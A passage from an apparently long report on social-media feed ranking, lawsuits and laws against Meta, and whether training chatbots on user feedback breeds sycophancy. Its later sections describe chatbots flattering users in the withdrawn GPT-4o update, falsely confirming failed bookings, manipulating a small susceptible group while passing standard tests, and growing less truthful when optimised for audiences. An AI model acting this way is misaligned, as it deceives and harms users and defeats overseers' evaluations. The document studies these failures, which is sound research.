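| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | not significant |
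| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 SD |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD, enough to move the average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues equate this with about two and a half years of the national rise in polarization. They also compare it with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5-degree change came from people feeling cooler towards their own.

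People also became slightly more trusting of others in general, by 1.7 points out of 100. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. People did not know more about the news either, even when the ranking had added news to their feeds.

The new rankings barely changed how long people used the platforms. Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, changing it should have lowered use. So at least one platform could probably make its feed less divisive without losing users' time to its rivals.

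Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD). The decline came mainly from Add News (0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064 SD). Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they liked. The ranking that also pushed down toxic posts had no significant effect on reported experience, so it looks like the best of the five.

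Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging content can improve some outcomes for society, but their evidence for bridging itself is weak. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the flood-rescue example, had no significant effect on polarization, and neither did moving bridging posts up without moving toxic ones down. Reducing outrage may have mattered more than promoting bridging posts, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

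The overall result could also be a fluke. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, as was the result of the earlier experiment on X, which makes a fluke less likely.

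### From an extension to a whole platform

The sample is the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, out of 17,095 who installed it. Only 3,739 of them answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to keep an experimental extension for months, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned that way.

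The extension worked only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones. Participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. If someone does 40% of it there, and the effect grows in proportion to how much of the feed changes, then changing the phone feed too would raise the effect from 0.027 SD to about 0.07 SD. Proportional growth is a guess, and the effect would still be small.

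Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people who feel less hostile would share less hostile material with their friends, and creators would adapt to the new rewards. Like other experiments on individual users, this one could not measure either effect.

The creators' response is harder to predict. A politician who learns that compassion brings reach might become more constructive, or might only add a sentence of sympathy to the start of each attack. Facebook's 2018 change was also supposed to encourage meaningful conversation, but it rewarded arguments. Writers would soon learn what the classifiers respond to, so a platform would have to keep checking the classifiers against what people think of the posts.

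### Letting users choose the target

With bridging, someone other than the user still decides what a good feed is. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, give that decision to the user. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each of the 19 basic values in Schwartz's list, and the user says how much each value should count:

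$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_v w_{u,v}\,x_{i,v}$$

Here *x* is how strongly post *i* expresses value *v*, and *w* is the weight, possibly negative, that user *u* gives that value. The formula has the same form as X's ranking score, but it contains no predictions of what the user will do, and the company's staff don't set the weights.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own X feed ranked by values and by engagement, without labels, and tried to pick out the value-ranked one. They could tell the two apart, but less well when they had combined several values. The two rankings were almost unrelated, and on average put two posts in the same order only about 53% of the time (Kendall's τ = 0.06).

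The controls work as intended, at least when people keep them simple. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether people are better off after a few months with value-ranked feeds, or whether they keep using them. Someone who turns up "caring" and turns down "pleasure" might approve of the resulting feed but seldom open it.

Survey-based targets require less effort from users, because the system predicts most people's answers instead of asking them. The best evidence for these targets is Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, in which people felt better off after seeing articles picked to match their ideals. But predicted answers are often inaccurate, and ranking by stated preference can hide the other side's views, as it did in Milli and colleagues' study. It therefore seems safer to use surveys to correct an engagement score than to replace it.

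A more basic weakness of optional controls is that most people never change their settings. Making a chronological feed the default would reach these people, but it is a crude fix. In Guess and colleagues' experiment on Facebook, a chronological feed reduced uncivil content but increased untrustworthy content, and it did not detectably change political attitudes.

### What judges and governments have required

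Legal action has taken several forms, and few of them touch the ranking.

| Action | Change to recommendations | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | None | None |
| New Mexico order | Meta may not recommend minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to | 90 hours a month for under-18s; no notifications at night or in school hours |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Under-18s can choose a non-personalised feed | Two hours a day and a night block for under-18s, unless a parent lifts them |
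| California's SB 976 | No personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent | One hour a day on a minor's default feed |
| EU Digital Services Act | Every user can choose a feed without profiling; large platforms must reduce risks from their recommenders | Depends on the case |

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Such a verdict makes the current design more expensive to keep, though it does not tell a company what to change. That cost could multiply because a federal appeals court let thousands of similar lawsuits go ahead on 10 August (CBS News, *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*).

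### Why a judge left Meta's algorithms alone

New Mexico's case against Meta shows how hard it is to get a court to change a ranking. Judge Bryan Biedscheid accepted in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that content recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people, on top of a jury's $375 million penalty for misleading them about the risks. But he did not order any change to how Meta's algorithms work.

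He gave three reasons. The state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". Granting them would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, an intrusion he compared to putting a polluting factory into receivership. It would also probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. He was also unwilling to ban infinite scroll or autoplay at one company while its competitors kept them.

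The ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults is the exception. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers". The ban applies to a particular output, unlike a demand for a safer algorithm, and anyone with the logs can check whether Meta is obeying it. States that want to change a feed might do better with rules this specific, although a rule about which posts a feed may recommend would raise the free-speech problem more directly than one about accounts.

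The time limit is loose. Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, so a teenager could spend six hours on Instagram one day and none the next. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the measures apply only in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them, and that the company says it will appeal. An appeal would pause the order's five-year term if Meta posts a bond.

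### Meta's $17 billion settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, ending a federal trial in California that had begun the week before. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Spread evenly, that is less than 1% a year of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so the product changes in the settlement may matter more than the money.

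The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes the settlement requires. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day by default and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must silence notifications overnight and during school hours, and hide like counts. It must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in total, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

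A federal judge approved the deal for 29 states on the day it was announced, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. Meta has four to six months to introduce most of the protections for teenagers and a year for its age checks, so the effects of these measures are not yet known.

The non-personalised feed is the only part of the settlement that changes the ranking. Meta must offer it to teenagers, but they have to choose it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a missed opportunity in an interview for *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She pointed out that few people change their defaults and that the option covers only the home feed. She also doubts that users need a chronological feed, and would rather let them pick the topics and people that shape their recommendations.

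For everyone who keeps the personalised feed, the time limit changes Meta's incentives only for use beyond two hours. Meta no longer earns anything from a video that is "moreish" (Kleinberg and colleagues' term) enough to keep a teenager scrolling past that point, but such a video is worth as much as before in the first hour. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that infinite scroll also stays.

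A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement tries to address this by making about $5 billion of the payment depend on Meta's rivals. If they accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments, Meta pays the extra money, its daily limit drops to one hour and its night block expands to 10 p.m.–7 a.m. Bansal and Hendrix name the rivals as TikTok, YouTube and Snap, while Meta's account, in IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*, mentions only TikTok and YouTube. A joint limit would come closer to the collective exit that many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted, and it would avoid burdening one company alone, which worried Biedscheid.

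Outsiders may struggle to find out whether these changes work. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but its recommendations are non-binding and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential. Meta also plans to fund a research foundation and give it data from users who consent. Meta would help most by randomising the order of the changes during the rollout, giving some teenagers the time limit first and others the prompt to turn off personalisation. If it introduces everything at once, researchers won't be able to separate the effect of a different feed from the effect of spending less time on it.

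### Laws aimed at the feed itself

California has gone further than the settlement. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's verifiable consent. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, but Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). He ruled only that the companies were unlikely to win their free-speech challenge, so the case isn't over.

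SB 976 would break the feedback loop for most young users, because their behaviour would stop shaping what they see. The law doesn't specify what should replace the personalised feed, so a platform could show every 14-year-old in California the same popular videos, which might be no better for them. The same law introduces the one-hour limit, so here too it will be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

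The EU's Digital Services Act applies to adults too. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok would have to change its recommender. The Commission's investigation of Facebook and Instagram, opened in May 2024, covers addictive design and "rabbit holes" for children.

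European regulators can ask for more than American judges partly because the First Amendment doesn't constrain them. But they still face Biedscheid's other problem, which is specifying exactly what a less harmful recommender would do.

### The free-speech objection

Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar, argues in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026) that the states used the Meta settlement to obtain restrictions they could not lawfully have imposed. He calls this "jawboning", meaning that a government pressures a company into limiting speech that the government may not limit itself. Meta had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion, so it was under pressure to settle.

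Kosseff objects to several parts of the deal. Meta must show teenagers less "age inappropriate" content, including gambling and risky stunts, and fewer of the posts its rules already prohibit on subjects such as eating disorders. He fears that teenagers will lose helpful information along with the harmful kind. Age checks require information about everyone, which threatens adults' anonymity on the apps. In 2025 a federal appeals court provisionally blocked a California rule on like counts that was similar to the one Meta has now accepted.

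One reply is that Meta agreed to the terms. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who also worries about censorship, told Jackson that Meta's agreement largely settles the constitutional questions, and that even users whose speech the terms affect may have no way to challenge them. The agreement is a weaker answer to the moral question than to the legal one. Kosseff contends that Meta can give up its own rights but not those of millions of users, whom nobody asked.

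Another reply is that most of these rules concern a product's design rather than anyone's message. For example, a notification at 2 a.m. wakes a child whatever its content. The argument is convincing for the rules on time limits and notifications, which apply equally to all posts, but not for the content standards. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about design. Biedscheid also relied on the distinction between design and message when he ordered Meta to hide like counts, although the appeals court had been unwilling to let California do much the same.

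The dispute is hardest to resolve for ranking, because ordering posts is both a design choice and a choice about speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about which content to allow. Davila distinguished those decisions from personalisation. He wrote that a feed that predicts what a teenager will watch is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", since the company recommends cat videos because its model predicts clicks, not because it has a view about cats. But a day later, Biedscheid treated algorithmic recommendations as a feature with clear First Amendment implications.

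Comparing a feed to a mirror is inaccurate for some feeds. Staff at X decided how much weight to give a reply, and Epstein and colleagues found that the resulting feed did not match what users said they valued. Still, a company that sets those weights to maximise engagement isn't expressing an opinion, and Davila's argument depends on that point.

His reasoning implies that a feed that promotes compassion and demotes outrage would have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks by clicks, because the platform is making a value judgement. It also implies that a law requiring bridging would be harder to defend than one that turns personalisation off, because it would impose the government's judgement about good speech. In the United States, bridging will therefore probably have to come from the companies. Of these, X has the least evidence that bridging would reduce the time users spend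 on its platform.

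## Does training chatbots on user feedback create the same loop?

A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so it can match that person's wording, mood and opinions much more closely than a feed, which can only choose among existing posts. If the chatbot's developer also trains it on users' reactions, it may become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

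In a full feedback loop, users' reactions change the chatbot, and the chatbot's replies change how users react later. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect.

### From ratings to replies

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, outlines how it trains its models. OpenAI starts with a model that can already write and trains it on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. The model then answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

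One common signal comes from preference training. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that accounts for their choices, usually through the formula

$$P(\text{reply 1 beats reply 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well.

| | Recommender | Chatbot |
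|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Items that already exist | Any reply it can write |
| What people supply | Clicks, replies, watch time | Ratings, or choices between replies |
| What the software predicts | What this user will do | What raters would prefer |
| Where the prediction acts | In every refresh of the feed | Mainly in training |
| What adapts between trainings | The user's history | The conversation and any saved memories |

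If the raters are paid staff, their biases can make a chatbot sycophantic, but there is no loop because the chatbot's users play no part in training it. The first link exists only if users provide the ratings or the company chooses between versions based on how users respond.

### How a mild preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) magnifies a bias in the ratings. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reply's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means the developer pushes harder for high scores and lets the model move further from the original.

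Suppose a user mistakenly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Before preference training, the chatbot agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the mistake in 70%. Raters who see one reply of each kind pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5<sup>β</sup>.

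| Strength of training (β) | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The raters were nearly evenly split, but the strongly trained chatbot agrees almost every time. Training would have less effect on a chatbot that started with high confidence in its answers. If it initially agreed in only 1% of replies, a β of 5 would raise that to 7%.

Some systems generate several replies and deliver the one with the highest score. In this example, choosing the best of four also produces agreement 76% of the time, because the system picks an agreeing reply whenever at least one of the four agrees. Only the order of the scores matters, so the result would be the same if 51% of raters preferred agreement. Real scores vary more within each kind of reply than in this example, which makes the effect less extreme.

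Raters' dislike of blatant flattery offers some protection against training a chatbot to agree too much, but mostly when the training is light. Suppose a chatbot has ten equally common ways of agreeing with a user. Raters slightly prefer nine of them to a correction (55% of the time) but almost never pick the tenth, which is blatant flattery (1%). Agreement then scores lower on average than a correction, and very light training (β = 0.1) reduces it slightly, from 30% to 29.6% of replies. Stronger training (β = 5) raises it to 51%, because it eliminates the blatant reply and favours the other nine. A developer who checked only the lightly trained version would wrongly conclude that training on these ratings reduces agreement.

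Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user higher than factual accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

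Preference training pushed replies towards correction rather than agreement on most of these prompts. Still, the one chatbot compared before and after full preference training was more sycophantic afterwards.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent rater may notice the mistake. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, a thumbs-up from a user is a riskier signal than a paid rater's choice.

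### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

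The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It notes that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

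Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood this to be the first time the company had added such a reward. He thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, in a comment quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. But in its first statement about the episode, partly reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Both accounts could be true if the company had previously used the ratings in some other way.

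Users' reactions also affected the decision to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. Krueger and colleagues had warned about this kind of selection in recommenders. Choosing the version that users liked could have favoured a flattering one even if no user ratings had been used in training.

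OpenAI later admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up, like a week-long test of a feed, measures only a short-term reaction. Someone may be grateful when a chatbot encourages them to quit their job, but feel differently when they have to pay the rent.

The episode is good evidence that the first link can operate in a real product, though OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, or a comparison with a model trained without it. The update was live for only a few days, so there was little time for users to change in response and for their new ratings to train the next model.

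### Learning whom to flatter

A chatbot's average behaviour across all users can hide much worse behaviour towards a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Carroll and another member of the team, Dragan, had earlier worked on penalties for preference shifts in recommenders.

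The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they retrained the chatbot on the ratings, and they repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations covered emotional support, travel bookings, advice on risky decisions, and politics.

At first, the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in all four settings, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. When a booking failed, for instance, the user couldn't see the booking system and gave poor ratings to an honest report of the error, so the chatbot learned to falsely confirm the booking. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

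Most real users wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a habit that harms them, so in the emotional-support setting the researchers made only some users do so, and varied their share. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of susceptible users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these hints.

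The other 98% of users didn't protect the susceptible 2%, because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. Suppose a susceptible user rates encouragement +1 and anyone else rates it −1. A chatbot that had to treat everyone alike would average −0.96 by encouraging people, so training would stop it from doing so. A chatbot that can recognise the 2% can encourage only them and avoid the negative ratings. Training on feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because the chatbot usually has no information about them and can learn only what pleases them on average.

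Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity detected no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. This would be expected if few test questions resemble those users' messages. If a chatbot agreed with users' mistakes 10% of the time, and training raised that to 50% for only 2% of users, its average across all users would rise only to 10.8%.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped giving false confirmations and began to discourage people from making the trip, which is harder to catch.

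The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they describe some of the simulated ratings as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary training method can lead a chatbot to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but it doesn't show how many such people use real chatbots or how those people would rate them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after training on user feedback.

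The results fit Russell's argument about changing users less well than the view that systems optimise the wrong measure. Each emotional-support conversation contained a single reply, so the chatbot couldn't earn later rewards by changing the user. It learned only what already pleased them. The advice setting came closer to Russell's case, because the chatbot swayed the simulated user's decision and earned better ratings afterwards. Extending the planning horizon to as many as ten steps made training unstable and didn't noticeably increase harm. Long-term steering by chatbots therefore remains possible but has little experimental support.

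### Writing for an audience

People also use chatbots to write posts, adverts and speeches, so chatbots become part of the producers' feedback loop. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. Each model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two social media posts about a news story. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different people, chose between the two and gave reasons. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choices. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

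The table shows the results for that version. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model's messages no more than the original's. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | False or misleading before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
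| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. Some were small, such as a post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

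Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. El and Zou correctly report this as a 188.6% increase, which makes it sound larger. Their conclusion that competing for an audience consistently erodes honesty is too strong, because Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but barely more popular, so winning the audience can't explain much of that change. Any further training on a model's own writing might make it a little less careful. Researchers could test this by training a third model on posts picked at random and checking whether it also became less accurate.

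Real people partly shared the simulated audience's taste. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version 520 times (56%). This supports using simulated audiences to improve sales pitches, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches.

### Memory and long conversations

A chatbot can adapt to a user without retraining because its input includes the conversation so far, just as the input to X's ranking model includes a user's history. If a user has rejected three corrections, the input for the fourth reply includes those rejections. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement slightly more often when the user had challenged an earlier answer than when the user had only suggested a wrong one.

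Saved memories can carry the adaptation into later conversations. Suppose a saved memory that the user likes encouragement raises the untrained chatbot's chance of agreeing from 30% to 50%. With the same raters and a β of 5, the trained chatbot would agree 88% of the time, compared with 76% without the memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Williams and colleagues warn that a user could unintentionally use memory to teach a chatbot harmful behaviour that appears only with that user, so a test with a blank account would miss it.

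Memory can also reduce sycophancy. A record that someone has asked for blunt criticism, or has regretted a similar decision, gives a chatbot more reason to disagree with them. The effect depends on whether the chatbot uses the history to work out what would help the person or what they would like to hear.

### When the output becomes data

OpenAI's chatbots also learn from examples of ideal replies, some written by existing models, so a new model could learn to flatter from an older one if the company didn't filter those replies carefully. This risk is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't said that it contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

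Some recommenders now also use language models, for example to describe users, fill gaps in the data or pick items. Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated what happens when the results are fed back as training data in *EchoTrace*. They used records of film ratings, book purchases and business reviews, and divided the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, they recommended as many items to each person as that person had actually chosen, assumed that every recommendation was accepted, and retrained the system.

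The language models often made up information. When GPT-4o inferred film viewers' occupations from their viewing, 93% of its answers were wrong, partly because it labelled many people film critics, an occupation that didn't exist in the data. A different language model, which picked items directly, recommended nonexistent items 4–13% of the time. These errors persisted through all five periods. Recommendations from the systems that used GPT-4o for profiles or extra data also favoured popular items more than people's real choices did.

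Park and colleagues then checked which item in each person's history the item-picking model weighted most heavily. For 86–92% of people, it was one the system had added. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a self-reinforcing loop. But when they replaced half of the added items with things people had chosen themselves, the figure fell to 45–65%. The histories then contained about half as many added items, which could explain a fall of that size even if the model doesn't favour its own past choices.

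The film recommender became up to 6% worse at finding what people had really watched when all the new data came from its recommendations, but 24% better when half came from real choices. Nobody accepts every recommendation, so the first result is a stress test, and the second is closer to how a real service would behave.

### Written principles and release tests

A feed ranked by engagement has no other standard, but a chatbot's developer can also reward correct answers, consult experts and write down how the model should behave. On a mathematics problem, a proof checker can reward a correct answer whether or not it agrees with the user. The main signal in OpenAI's training had limited sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, whereas Facebook took three years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

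As a further safeguard, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of replies that endorse a mistake. In the Great Wall example, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the raters' bias and hold agreement at 30%. The penalty wouldn't remove the agreement already present before training, and the developer would need software that reliably detects agreement, including implied agreement.

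OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised it in October 2026 so that models would use good judgement where their instructions run out. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it expects them to want to hear it, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part covers how to use conversations and memories to understand what people intend.

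The revised Spec also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under the Spec, the model should consider how users might feel after more thought, for example about sending an angry email, without treating its guess as their decision. This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between an impulsive self and a deliberate one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

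Principles help only if training and release decisions follow them. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Afterwards it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if users liked the model. These changes address its mistakes, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that a general test could still miss a chatbot that flatters only certain people. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec.

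The measurements by Shapira and colleagues are recent, but they cover only public reward models and small open chatbots. They can't show how often commercial chatbots in late 2026 give in to a mistaken user, or whether OpenAI's new tests have made this less common.

### What developers could disclose

X's published ranking weights let outsiders see how much more a reply counted than a like. A chatbot developer could similarly disclose whether thumbs ratings, return visits or conversation length affect training, and by how much. It would also have to disclose which of these it uses to decide which version to release, because it could remove thumbs data from training and still release the model that got the most thumbs-ups.

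A list of signals would show whether the first link exists in a given product, but not how strong it is. To measure its strength, the developer could train two versions of the chatbot that differ only in whether training uses user feedback, and give both the same prompts from mistaken users. It would need about 3,800 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 12%. The company could easily generate that many with its own model, without exposing anyone to a worse chatbot.

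The prompts should include long conversations and accounts with saved memories. The developer should report results separately for different kinds of users, because an effect on 2% of them would be hard to see in an overall average. Standard tests may not represent the people most at risk, so an independent auditor would also need to examine an anonymized sample of the conversations used in training.

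Training records can't show whether users change in response. A company could test this second link by randomly assigning people to the two versions for several months, provided both had passed its safety checks, and then moving everyone to the same version. If people who had used the more agreeable version rated accurate corrections lower than the other group did, their feedback would push the next model further towards agreement, completing the loop.

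## What chatbots and generated feeds do to the people who use them

Outside researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and see how the people change, even though they can't retrain a commercial chatbot. They have done this mostly to study relationships and wellbeing, and there is less evidence on politics and work.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. In one case, described in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), someone asked if they had been wrong to spend two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

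In a study by Cheng and colleagues, people responding to general requests for advice endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and AI models did much more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts is zero only because the researchers selected them for that judgment. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, therefore seems to be a gap in percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so newer ones may behave differently.

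Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which people received either an agreeable response or one that did not simply take their side.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
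| A conflict from their own life, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. On a seven-point scale, willingness to make amends was about 4.9 after the less agreeable chatbot and 4.4 after the agreeable one. Everyone in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the agreeable one made people more stubborn or the other made them more willing to apologise. The experiment also measured people's intentions, but not whether they later apologised.

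Labelling the reply as AI-written made no significant difference to either outcome. People rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again, but they thought both kinds of chatbot were equally objective. A developer who trains a chatbot on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

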